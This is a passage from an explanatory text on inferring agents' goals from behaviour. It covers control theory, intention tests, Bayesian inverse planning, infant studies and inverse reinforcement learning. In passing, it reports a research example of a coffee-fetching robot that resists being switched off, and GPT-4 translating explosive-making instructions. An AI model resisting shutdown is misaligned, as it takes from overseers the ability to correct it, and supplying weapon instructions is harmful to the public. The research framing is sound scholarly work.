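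Tugby points out that philosophers ran into the same trouble when they tried to define fragility as breaking if struck. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what the animal would do, rather than as a summary of what it would do. The proposal Okasha finds most promising is that a goal-directed process involves an inner state that represents the goal, not necessarily consciously, and helps to cause the behaviour. This accounts for the salmon, which can represent a stream that no longer exists. It is less clear that it covers a torpedo, let alone a tadpole turning into a frog, and Okasha takes seriously the possibility that the cases have nothing in common except how they strike us.

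Some agents have only one means of reaching their goal. Kodaj imagines a rat that reaches the food from one entrance to the maze but starts scratching its ear when placed at any other, and he says that such a rat is not after the food. That sounds right for a healthy rat, but it sounds wrong to say that a paralysed patient who can move only one eyelid is not trying to call a nurse when she blinks. A defender of persistence could say that the patient will blink again if nobody comes, but repeating the only available action is not using a different means. The defender could also say that she would shout if she could, which relies on the "what if" statements again.

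Kodaj credits the philosopher Andrew Woodfield with a trick for giving any agent more means. If we move the defective rat's starting point by a single molecule, it will still find the food, so it now succeeds from two starting points, and soon from thousands. Kodaj answers that we should describe the starting points and the end at the same level of detail. At any sensible level, the patient still has only one means.

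So varied means are not necessary for having a goal. Okasha adds that people often drop a goal when the first attempt fails, or pursue it too erratically to be called persistent. If the marble counts as using varied means, then they are not sufficient either. They are still evidence of a goal, and often strong evidence. If an agent moves differently every time and the same result follows, then either something about the result guides the movements or some simpler mechanism happens to lead there. An observer who can rule out the simpler mechanism can conclude that something about the result guides the movements. The three tests below are ways to rule it out, and none requires a finished definition of a goal.

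### Disturbing a quantity

William T. Powers, an American who had worked as a control engineer, proposed that organisms act to keep certain perceptions near preferred values. He set out this idea, perceptual control theory, in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). The theory remains a minority view in psychology, but it includes a useful procedure, the test for the controlled variable, that people can use without accepting the rest of the theory.

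1. Guess at a quantity that the agent may be holding steady.
2. Apply a mild disturbance to it, having first worked out how far it would move if the agent did nothing.
3. Compare the actual change with that prediction. If they are about the same, give up the guess and try another.
4. If the actual change is much smaller, find out what cancelled the disturbance, and check that it was the agent's own action.
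5. Stop the agent from sensing the quantity. If the quantity stays just as steady, the agent was not controlling it.

Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end and a volunteer holds the other, with the knot above a dot on the table. The experimenter has privately asked the volunteer to keep the knot over the dot. When the experimenter's hand moves away from the dot, the volunteer's hand does too, and an onlooker usually guesses that the volunteer was told to mirror the experimenter's movements.

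The two guesses can be separated by replacing the volunteer's band with one twice as stiff. The knot stays still only if the two bands pull on it equally hard, so when the experimenter pulls back 10 centimetres, the volunteer now has to pull back 5. A volunteer who was mirroring would pull back 10, and the knot would slide about 3.3 centimetres off the dot. In fact, the hand movements stop matching and the knot stays on the dot. If a card hides the knot from the volunteer, the knot begins to drift.

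The marble does badly on this test. A steady sideways push moves it up the wall of the bowl to the point where its weight balances the push, and it stays there until the push stops. It moves as far as step 2 predicts, so there is no shortfall to attribute to an agent.

The test shows what an agent is holding steady, but not why. The volunteer may keep the knot over the dot because someone asked, to be polite, or for a fee. Holding the knot still is an instrumental goal, and nothing about the rubber bands will reveal the goal it serves. A null result can also mislead, since an agent may tolerate a small disturbance but correct a larger one.

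### Variation that doesn't matter

Sometimes the observer need not disturb anything, because movements vary by themselves from one attempt to the next. Suppose someone presses on two separate force sensors, one under each index finger. On three attempts the fingers press with these forces, in newtons:

| Attempt | First finger | Second finger | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
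| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Each finger's force varies, and the difference between the two varies even more, but their total stays the same. The first finger averages 5.33 newtons and the second 4.67, each with a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of 1.56. If the two forces varied independently, their variances would add up to 3.11, and the total would typically differ from its average by about 1.8 newtons. The total stays constant because whenever one finger presses harder, the other presses more lightly by the same amount.

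In *The uncontrolled manifold concept* (1999), John Scholz and Gregor Schöner made this into a general method. All the pairs of forces that add up to 10, such as 4 and 6 or 7 and 3, lie on a straight line. The observer splits the variation into a part along that line, which doesn't change the total, and a part across it, which does. Here the first part is 3.11 and the second is zero. With real data neither would be zero, and much more variation along the line than across it would suggest that the person is controlling the total. The observer then repeats the analysis for other candidates, such as the difference between the fingers, and compares the results. Scholz and Schöner applied the method to people standing up from a chair. The joint angles varied in combinations that kept the position of the body's centre of mass steady, while the height of the head seemed much less controlled.

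Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan explained why movements should have this pattern in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002). Correcting an error takes effort and can add new errors, because the noise in a muscle command grows with the size of the command. The best policy is therefore to correct only errors that affect the task. A person pressing with 4 and 6 newtons has nothing to correct. If she is pressing with 4 and 5, she needs one more newton, which either finger can supply.

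Three attempts are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The marble problem can also arise here. If the two fingers were holding up a tray that weighed 10 newtons, their forces would have to add up to 10 newtons whenever the tray was at rest, whether or not the person cared about the total. The method is informative only when nothing outside the agent constrains how the parts combine, and the surest way to check is to use Powers's test and push on one of the fingers.

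### Guaranteeing the outcome

The third test reverses the usual approach. The observer makes sure that the agent will get the suspected outcome anyway, and then looks at whether it still bothers to act. Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow without her, she would leave the watering can in the shed, so she was watering them to make them grow. The example comes from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, who turn the idea into a formal definition. To a first approximation, an agent intends an outcome o by doing a if there is an alternative a′ such that

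U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed),

where U is how well the agent expects to do by its own lights.

In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −10, and he does not care about the car. Lighting the fire is then worth 90 and doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob were going to get the payment anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 90, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he did not intend to destroy it, though he may well have known it would burn. Ward and colleagues are trying to identify what Bob was trying to achieve, which is separate from what he is to blame for.

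People often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps others, makes her look good and reduces her tax. Each of these is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, so giving is worth 18 − 10 = 8. If one of the three were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth 6, and she would still give. If any two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 12, and she would stop. The definition therefore allows sets of outcomes that would together be enough to make her stop, provided that none of the outcomes could be left out. Each of Alice's three reasons belongs to such a set. The charity's newsletter, which she also gets, does not, because removing it from a set never changes whether she would give.

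Bob's values can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition of intention that relies only on behaviour. An outcome counts as intended if fixing it makes the agent change what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice after every such intervention and keeps to its original action only when that is strictly better than the alternative. Few real agents fully meet the first condition.

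They then apply the idea to software. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels like this and another on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The two would have behaved much the same on ordinary levels, but they differed when a coin was placed directly in front of them. The first agent still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was evidently not enough of a reason for its behaviour. The second agent no longer headed for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

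They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Under instructions to get the user to say "banana", it answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the question mentioned an apple instead. These responses match what the definition predicts, although the researchers had to judge which changes in wording were meaningful.

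Telling an agent that something has already happened also gives it information, so an observer can't assume that the agent is responding only to the outcome being guaranteed. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the product, much as a man on his way to murder his uncle might run over a pedestrian without realising it was his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

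### What each intervention reveals

Blocking an agent's path and guaranteeing it an outcome reveal different things about its objective. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot fetches coffee by acquiring beans and operating an espresso machine, and it resists anyone who tries to switch it off. If someone unplugs the machine and the robot goes to find another, that machine was only a means to something the robot is still pursuing. If someone hands the robot a bag of beans and it skips that step, it intended to acquire beans, but only for the sake of a later step. Similarly, if the robot knew for certain that nobody would switch it off, it would have no reason to resist.

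Blocking a means shows what the robot still pursues without it, and supplying an outcome shows which actions served only to produce that outcome. Neither shows whether the outcome is the robot's final goal or a means to something else. A robot given a finished cup of coffee will probably stop making one, whether it wants there to be coffee or wants a satisfied customer. To distinguish these goals, the observer has to satisfy the customer some other way, perhaps with tea, and see whether the robot still makes the coffee.

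Both interventions can also mislead. An agent that gives up at a barrier may have wanted the goal, but not enough to take the detour. An agent that carries on after getting the outcome may not have noticed it, may be acting from habit, or may have a history goal, like a marathon runner who wants to reach the finish line by running the whole course.

In a classic 1930 study, *The Role of Kinesthesis in Maze Learning*, D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to find food in a flooded maze. Some rats had to swim, while others could wade on a floor beneath the water. Once they had learned the route, Macfarlane switched the conditions. The change briefly put the rats off, but they kept taking the correct turns with little trouble, although swimming and wading use the muscles quite differently. They had evidently learned something other than a fixed series of muscle movements.

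A rat that takes the same route to food whether it is swimming or wading may not be pursuing the food, because it may merely have acquired the habit of turning left at the first junction. It helps to make the outcome unattractive while leaving the path and the outcome itself unchanged. Okasha describes such a test, due to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to spoil the reward for it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Dickinson also required the animal to be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward, and he argued that rats meet both standards. Okasha thinks this second requirement is too demanding.

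Detours need the same caution. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders, and they can take a roundabout route to their prey even when this means losing sight of it. They appear to survey the ground first, as if planning. According to Okasha, experiments have shown that the spider follows a simple rule, choosing which way to move based on whether it sees horizontal lines. In its usual surroundings, this rule leads it to the prey. The spider gets round obstacles that would stop a marble, but an observer who credited it with a plan would be wrong, and would make bad predictions about its behavior where the horizontal lines led somewhere else.

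### How finely can behaviour fix a goal?

All these tests compare candidates that someone has already thought of. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that there will always be more candidates, because anyone can make a goal more specific. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse that heads for some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or only to secure it for later. In general, adding a condition pₙ₊₁ to a goal with conditions p₁ to pₙ gives another goal, and behaviour that fits the new goal also fits the original. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits a system.

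An observer can often settle one such question at a time. Kodaj gives the example of a rat that always defecates after it eats. To find out whether defecating is part of its goal, an observer can arrange for it to eat without defecating afterwards and see whether it is any less keen on the food. With the tennis player, an organiser could offer a certain win by the narrowest possible score. If she accepts, the margin did not matter much. If she refuses, she may have cared about the margin or she may have wanted to play the match, and the organiser would have to make another offer to find out which.

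The regress is real, but it may not support so strong a conclusion. A ruler marked in millimetres doesn't settle finer differences, but lengths are still objective. There are also some differences that the agent could not respond to. If a mouse cannot tell two brands of cheese apart by any means, it is hard to see what it would mean for the mouse to want one and not the other. Rajcic and Søgaard offer the partial answer that an agent's surroundings help determine its goal. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without being aware of it.

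Looking inside the agent, as Okasha suggests, may not reveal its objective either. Rajcic and Søgaard tried something like this with up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks. They trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that their choice of classifier may partly explain the failure, though both a linear and a non-linear one failed. The tasks were simple ones that involved sorting data points, so the result is little evidence about animals or systems that act over time.

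Their objection is strongest when the agent has never had to consider the difference between the possible goals. A player who has only thought about winning may not have decided whether she cares about the margin, just as the holidaymaker with the brochures had not yet chosen between Lisbon and the hills. If an organiser offers the player the narrow win, she will answer, but she may be deciding only then whether the margin matters to her.

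## How observers weigh rival goals by the means chosen

Often an observer cannot close a square or hand the agent its prize, and has to make do with watching. The agent's choice of means is still evidence, because some goals would have made that choice more likely than others. Bayesian goal inference, also called inverse planning, turns this idea into a calculation. For a goal g and observed actions a,

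P(g | a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g).

P(g), the prior probability, is how likely the observer thought the goal was before watching. P(a | g), the likelihood, is how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every goal on her list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The environment affects both numbers. For example, a detour is surprising unless a wall is in the way.

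To get the likelihoods, the observer needs some idea of how an agent with each goal would behave. She could assume that it always takes the best action, but then a single false step would rule out the true goal for good. The usual remedy is noisy rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect under goal g if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the agent comes closer to always choosing the best one. Equally good actions are equally likely at any β.

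On the 3-by-3 grid, each move loses 1 point. A step away from the corner wastes two moves, the step itself and the one that makes up for it, so it is worth 2 points less than a step towards the corner. At β = 0.5 the step towards the corner is about 2.7 times as likely as the step away, and at β = 2 it is about 55 times as likely. An observer who assumes a low β will therefore give little weight to a wrong turn that would change her mind about the goal if she assumed a high β.

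### Three goals and six routes

Suppose β is so high that the agent only takes routes that serve its goal best, and picks among those at random. The route ENEN then has probability 1/6 under the goal "reach the corner", 1/4 under "reach it by way of the centre" and 1 under "follow ENEN exactly". The trip is most probable under the narrowest goal, but that goal may still be improbable, because few agents care about following one exact route. The table shows how the observer's confidence changes if it starts at 90% in the first goal, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, and the agent then takes ENEN repeatedly.

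| Trips by ENEN | Reach the corner | By way of the centre | Follow ENEN exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 5% |
| 2 | 62% | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% | 91% |

Suppose the agent makes five trips that all pass through the centre, but by varying routes. The variation rules out any goal of following a single route. Each trip is 1/4 ÷ 1/6 = 1.5 times as probable under "by way of the centre" as under "reach the corner", so the five together favour the centre goal by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. An observer with the priors in the table began at 10 to 1 in favour of the plain corner goal, so she would still lean slightly towards it. After a sixth such trip, she would consider the centre goal more probable.

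When many means would serve a goal, an observer who assumes the agent has that goal must divide probability among them, so each one gets only a small share. Repeated use of one means is therefore evidence for a narrower goal.

The figures depend on how the observer thinks the agent chooses. The agent might choose each move separately, as if tossing a coin whenever east and north are equally good. Two tosses settle a route along the edge and three settle one through the centre, so an agent that only wants the corner would cross the centre on half its trips instead of two-thirds. The same five trips would then favour the centre goal by 32 to 1.

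### Adults watching a dot in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three goals, marked A, B and C. The experimenters paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was.

When a solid wall stood in the dot's way and the dot went round it, people rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, since the detour was consistent with either. In other animations, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. The dot moved the same way, but people now thought B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

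The researchers compared people's ratings with four models, each making a different assumption about goals. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people predicted a new trip. The figures are correlations between each model and people's average judgements.

| Assumed goal | First experiment | Second | Third |
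|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with one subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the latest move points towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model, a crude rule of thumb, did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment. It failed mainly where the latest moves suited both A and B but the earlier path did not. When the dot had ignored the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them nearly equal probabilities. So people were using the whole path, but showing this required carefully chosen paths.

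The third experiment comes closest to the five trips through the centre. People saw a dot make up to four trips to the same marked goal from different starting points, then rated which of two routes it would take from a new start, a direct route or one through a particular midpoint. When all the earlier trips had detoured through that midpoint, people came to expect the indirect route. Their expectation grew with each further trip and was stronger when the detour was long. If the dot had only been getting round a wall, they did not infer a subgoal.

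Baker and colleagues point out a risk of overfitting, because enough subgoals will explain any path perfectly. Someone who strays from the usual way home might have wanted to go to the post office, or might just have wandered. Bayesian inference guards against overfitting by giving more complicated goals a lower prior, so it favors adding a subgoal only if that explains detours that would otherwise be coincidences.

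The correlations are impressive, but the experiments were small, the mazes were simple, and the experimenters had told participants that the dot was an agent with a goal. No single model fit best in all three comparisons. People seem to weigh goals in a roughly Bayesian way, but the kinds of goal they consider vary with the task.

### Infants and efficient action

Infants cannot give ratings, so researchers measure how long they look. An infant who has grown bored with a repeated scene tends to look longer at something unexpected. In studies published in 1995 and 1999, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed infants a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle, then removed the rectangle. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) recount in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* that infants of nine and twelve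 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it went straight to the large circle. They seemed to expect the most efficient means available, even though they had never seen the circle use it. Six-month-olds did not show this pattern.

An observer can expect the circle to act efficiently without crediting it with a mind. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. It crossed to get to the other side, or it crossed because it wanted to be there. The first answer mentions only the action and its outcome, while the second adds a desire. In their view, infants begin with explanations of the first kind and later extend them into the second.

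Looking times are hard to interpret because a scene can hold an infant's attention merely by looking different. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found in a preregistered meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, that visual novelty and novelty of meaning each affect infants' looking independently. The circle studies hold up fairly well against this worry, because the straight path was the newer sight and visual novelty alone should have made infants look longer at it.

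### The forehead and the lamp

In a better-known experiment on imitation from 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had an adult light up a box by leaning forward and touching it with their forehead. A week later, 67% of the 14-month-olds who had watched did the same, although using a hand would have been easier.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free. They showed the action to 27 infants in two versions. In one, the woman had a blanket round her shoulders and her hands in plain view. In the other, she said she was cold and held the blanket closed with both hands. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 75% of the first group used their heads, compared with 27% of the second. (The journal version, *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002),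 gave 69% and 21%.)

In Bayesian terms, a woman who wants to light the lamp is likely to use her forehead if her hands are full, because she has no better way to do it. If her hands are free, the forehead is an unlikely choice for that goal. Lighting the lamp with her head may then be the goal itself, or using her head may have some advantage that the infant can't see. Gergely and colleagues preferred the second explanation. All the infants also pressed the lamp with a hand, and nine of the twelve who used their heads had already lit it that way. They evidently wanted more than the light, possibly to find out what the odd method was good for or to get the woman to do it again.

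Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed a simpler explanation, that infants copied less when the woman was wrapped in a blanket because the sight distracted them. They first reproduced the original difference, with 10 of 14 infants using their heads in the hands-free group and 4 of 14 in the hands-occupied group. For a third group, the woman wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that infants could get used to it. Her hands were just as occupied, yet 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. If infants were reasoning about her constraints, the longer exposure should have made those constraints clearer and reduced the copying. A fourth group saw free hands flanked by two red smileys, and 8 of 15 copied. This rate fell between those of the first two groups, as the distraction account predicts, but did not differ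 reliably from either.

According to another account, motor resonance, infants copy best when the adult's posture matches one they would adopt themselves. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, and the woman did so only when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argued that the results behind this account have other explanations. The results from Beisert's third group also count against it, because those infants copied a woman whose hands were under a blanket.

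Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no difference between the free-hands and covered-hands conditions. Across two studies with 63 children, 12 of 26 used their heads after seeing free hands and 17 of 37 after seeing covered ones, 46% in both cases. Their procedure differed slightly from the original. The adult never said she was cold, the children waited between 10 and 30 minutes instead of a week, and the children in one of the two studies averaged over 16 months old. They also cite a successful replication, with 64.7% against 23.5%. The effect therefore seems to be real under some conditions, but it is weak evidence that infants judge means by their efficiency, and the jumping circle is better evidence.

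### Varied means as a sign of a goal

In all these calculations, the observer already assumes that what she is watching has a goal. If it reaches the same end by different means, that is evidence for her assumption.

Infants seem to use this cue from an early age. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) showed infants a box that varied its approach slightly but always took an efficient path. The infants attributed a goal to the box even though it looked nothing like a person or animal. Csibra concluded that variability is the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent. According to evidence reviewed by Beier and Carey (2013), infants by twelve months will treat even geometric figures as agents if the figures repeatedly reach the same end point by different paths.

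Infants can also use cues other than varied movement to identify a goal. Biro and colleagues describe an experiment in which a wooden rod moved by itself and had a visible effect on a toy. Those two cues were enough for older infants to treat the toy as the rod's goal, and only the youngest, at around six months, also needed to see the rod vary its movements. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, used an unfamiliar gesture in which a hand dropped backwards onto a toy. Six-month-olds treated the toy as the goal if the hand then moved it somewhere else.

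Many of these studies adapt a design that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and the experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. Woodward's infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. They apparently treated the toy, rather than the movement, as the goal of the reach.

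This result has not always been replicated. In *The pupil collaboration*, Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 30 nine-month-olds and found that looking times depended mainly on whether the hand took its familiar path, whichever toy it grasped. They also gave recordings of the infants' pupils, which widen in response to events, to seven teams of analysts. Two teams found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about the pattern. A 2019 multi-laboratory study they cite likewise found that infants seemed to anticipate the path of an action more than its goal. Infants in these experiments may have been learning the means and ignoring the goal.

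In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) separated the two possibilities, object and place, before the test phase. Some three-month-olds saw a person reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw her reach to the same place whatever was there. Each group took the constant feature to be the goal, although these infants could not yet reach for things themselves. They did not do so when the movements were passive. Their inference resembles the one from five varied trips through the centre, in which only the square that the agent cares about stays the same.

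### Plans that fail or turn back

Noisy rationality treats every mistake as a slip in a single action, but many mistakes arise earlier, in planning. Someone who walks up to a locked door and has to go back for the key took each step on purpose but didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces an algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, to infer the goals of such agents.

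The algorithm infers the goal of an agent that is assumed to plan with limited effort. The agent looks ahead until a randomly chosen budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or meets something unexpected.

1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it.
2. As each new action comes in, extend only the plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation.
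3. Give each hypothesis more weight the better it predicted what happened. The total weight on a goal is its estimated probability.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones. The algorithm can then also try new goals and plans, so that a goal it dropped too early can return.

One test took place in a maze where each key opened one door and the agent wanted one of three gems. In one run, the agent collected a key, set off, and turned back for a second key. The algorithm favoured the yellow gem until the agent turned back, then switched to the blue gem, which lay behind a second door. In another run, the agent used its first key to get closer to the blue gem before collecting two more keys that it needed, which permanently cut it off from the gem. The algorithm still settled on blue, because a short-sighted planner who wanted the blue gem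 would have done the same. A method that assumed agents can always reach their goals would have ruled out the blue gem.

The researchers compared sequential inverse plan search with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward function from behaviour and here used the noisy-rationality formula. The older method still favoured the yellow gem after the agent had turned back, because under that formula random slips make it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own moves. Eight people also judged the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which involved poor or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with sequential inverse plan search and at 0.51 with the older method, which is a large gap, though the sample was small.

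The results for accuracy are harder to interpret. A quarter of the way along the paths in the gem maze, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, while the older method did so 33% of the time, no better than chance. But the older method failed because its calculations did not converge in so large an environment. When the researchers gave it the paths in advance, it scored 44% at that stage and 80% three-quarters of the way along, where the new algorithm still scored 74%. In a much smaller taxi-driving task, the older method did better late in the path even without this help, scoring 92% to the new algorithm's 67%. The imperfect paths in these tests also came from the same model of planning that the new algorithm assumes. On paths produced by five people, the new algorithm scored 79% in the gem maze and 73% in a word-building task.

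### A missing goal or a fixed habit

These tests never involved more than 20 possible goals, and the true one was always among them. Outside the laboratory, the observer has to list the possible goals herself. Suppose that dogs are sleeping in the north-west and south-east corners of the grid, and the agent wants to reach the north-east corner without waking them. The four short routes that avoid the dogs are also the four that cross the centre. An observer who hasn't thought of the dogs will grow increasingly confident that the agent wants to visit the centre. After 20 trips, the odds of that goal over simply reaching the corner will have risen by a factor of more than 3,000.

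Her probabilities add up to 1 even if she has left goals off the list, so a high one shows only that a goal is more probable than the others she listed. She may discover that a goal is missing when her predictions fail. If the agent next starts from the middle of the east side, she will expect it to step west into the centre first, but it will go straight north. If she assumes a noisy agent, however, she may dismiss this as a slip. Something similar happened with the simplest model in Baker and colleagues' first experiment. It allowed only one fixed goal, so it had to treat purposeful detours as noise. It therefore fitted people's judgements best with β at 0.5, compared with 2 for the model in which goals could change. A surprisingly low β can thus indicate that a goal is missing. Errors that follow a pattern raise a different problem, because the formula assumes that mistakes are random.

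Habit can mislead the observer even when the list is complete. Suppose an agent only wants to reach the corner, happened to go by ENEN the first time, and has repeated that route ever since. After four trips, the observer in the table would be 91% sure that its goal was to follow ENEN exactly. Her mistake is to count four choices when the agent made only one. If it chose once and then repeated itself, the probability of all four trips is 1/6, the same as for the first trip alone, so the later trips should not have changed her estimate.

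She can allow for this by listing habit as a separate possibility. Suppose she splits her 90% for the corner goal evenly between an agent that chooses a route afresh on each trip and one that repeats its first choice. After four trips by ENEN, she will give about 88% to the habitual agent and 12% to the one whose goal is the route. More trips will hardly change these figures, because both agents would keep taking ENEN.

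The observer can separate them only by seeing the agent in a situation its routine does not fit, such as when a square on the route is closed or the agent starts from a new point. Baker and colleagues varied the starting point in their third experiment, and a midpoint that an agent visits from several directions is much harder to explain as part of a habitual route.

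## Which goals remain possible after behaviour has been observed

An observer who weighs goals by their probability can compare only the goals she has thought of. To avoid leaving out the true one, she could start with every possible reward function and rule out those inconsistent with the agent's behaviour. This is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, whereas here the observer knows the environment and the policy and must infer the reward function.

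The basic version of the problem assumes that the agent acts optimally, meaning no other policy would earn it more reward, and that it discounts later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a point that arrives one step later is worth 0.9 points now, and a point two steps later is worth 0.81.

### The set of compatible reward functions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that attach to states, where R(s) is what the agent earns on arriving in state s:

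(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward for each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy, P_a is the same table for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from there under its policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high after the policy's action as after any other action.

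Even in a corridor of three squares, many different rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. The agent can step left, step right or stay where it is, and the observer sees it step right from squares 1 and 2 and stay on square 3. If the rewards for the squares are R₁, R₂ and R₃ and the discount factor γ is 0.5, the values of the squares under this policy are R₁ + ½R₂ + ½R₃, R₂ + R₃ and 2R₃. The agent stays on square 3 when it could go back, so R₃ must be at least R₂. It leaves square 1 when it could stay, so R₁ cannot exceed the average of R₂ and R₃. These are the only constraints the policy places on the rewards. If R₃ is 1 and R₁ and R₂ can each be anything between 0 and 1, three-quarters of the possible combinations satisfy both. They include the obvious candidate, (0, 0, 1), but also (0, 0.9, 1), in which the middle square is nearly as rewarding as the last.

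Each inequality divides the space of reward functions along a flat boundary, so the reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides. This region always contains the constant reward functions, which assign every state the same reward, because any behaviour is optimal under them.

Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. In the corridor, that reward function is (0, 0, 1). This is a reasonable guess, but nothing the agent did favours it over (0, 0.9, 1). *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, describes a newer approach, dating from 2021, that estimates the whole region of reward functions compatible with the behaviour and puts off choosing one.

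### What moving the walls can show

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts. The first is representational ambiguity, which arises because adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. For example, subtracting 1 from the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and an agent with either set would behave the same way in any environment. They remove this ambiguity by rescaling every reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1.

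An agent whose reward is constant has no preferences, so it may do anything, including what an agent with preferences would do. This means no experiment can rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh therefore set this case aside and count a method as successful if it recovers the rewards of every agent that has preferences.

Experimental ambiguity remains when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments the observer has tried. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both reward functions fit this behaviour, so the observer moves the walls. One new layout shows that the agent values y. Another shows that it will choose y over x if x is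 at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

Distances like these limit how much y can be worth to the agent relative to x. Suppose γ is 0.8, the other squares are worth nothing, and the agent stays at whichever of the two it chooses. If it prefers y at 4 steps to x at 11, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) of what x is worth, because x is seven steps further away. If in another maze the agent leaves y for an x three steps further on, y can be worth at most 0.8² (64%) of what x is worth, because staying would have brought the next reward two steps sooner than going to x. Observing the agent in more mazes would narrow the range.

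### Finding the value of every state

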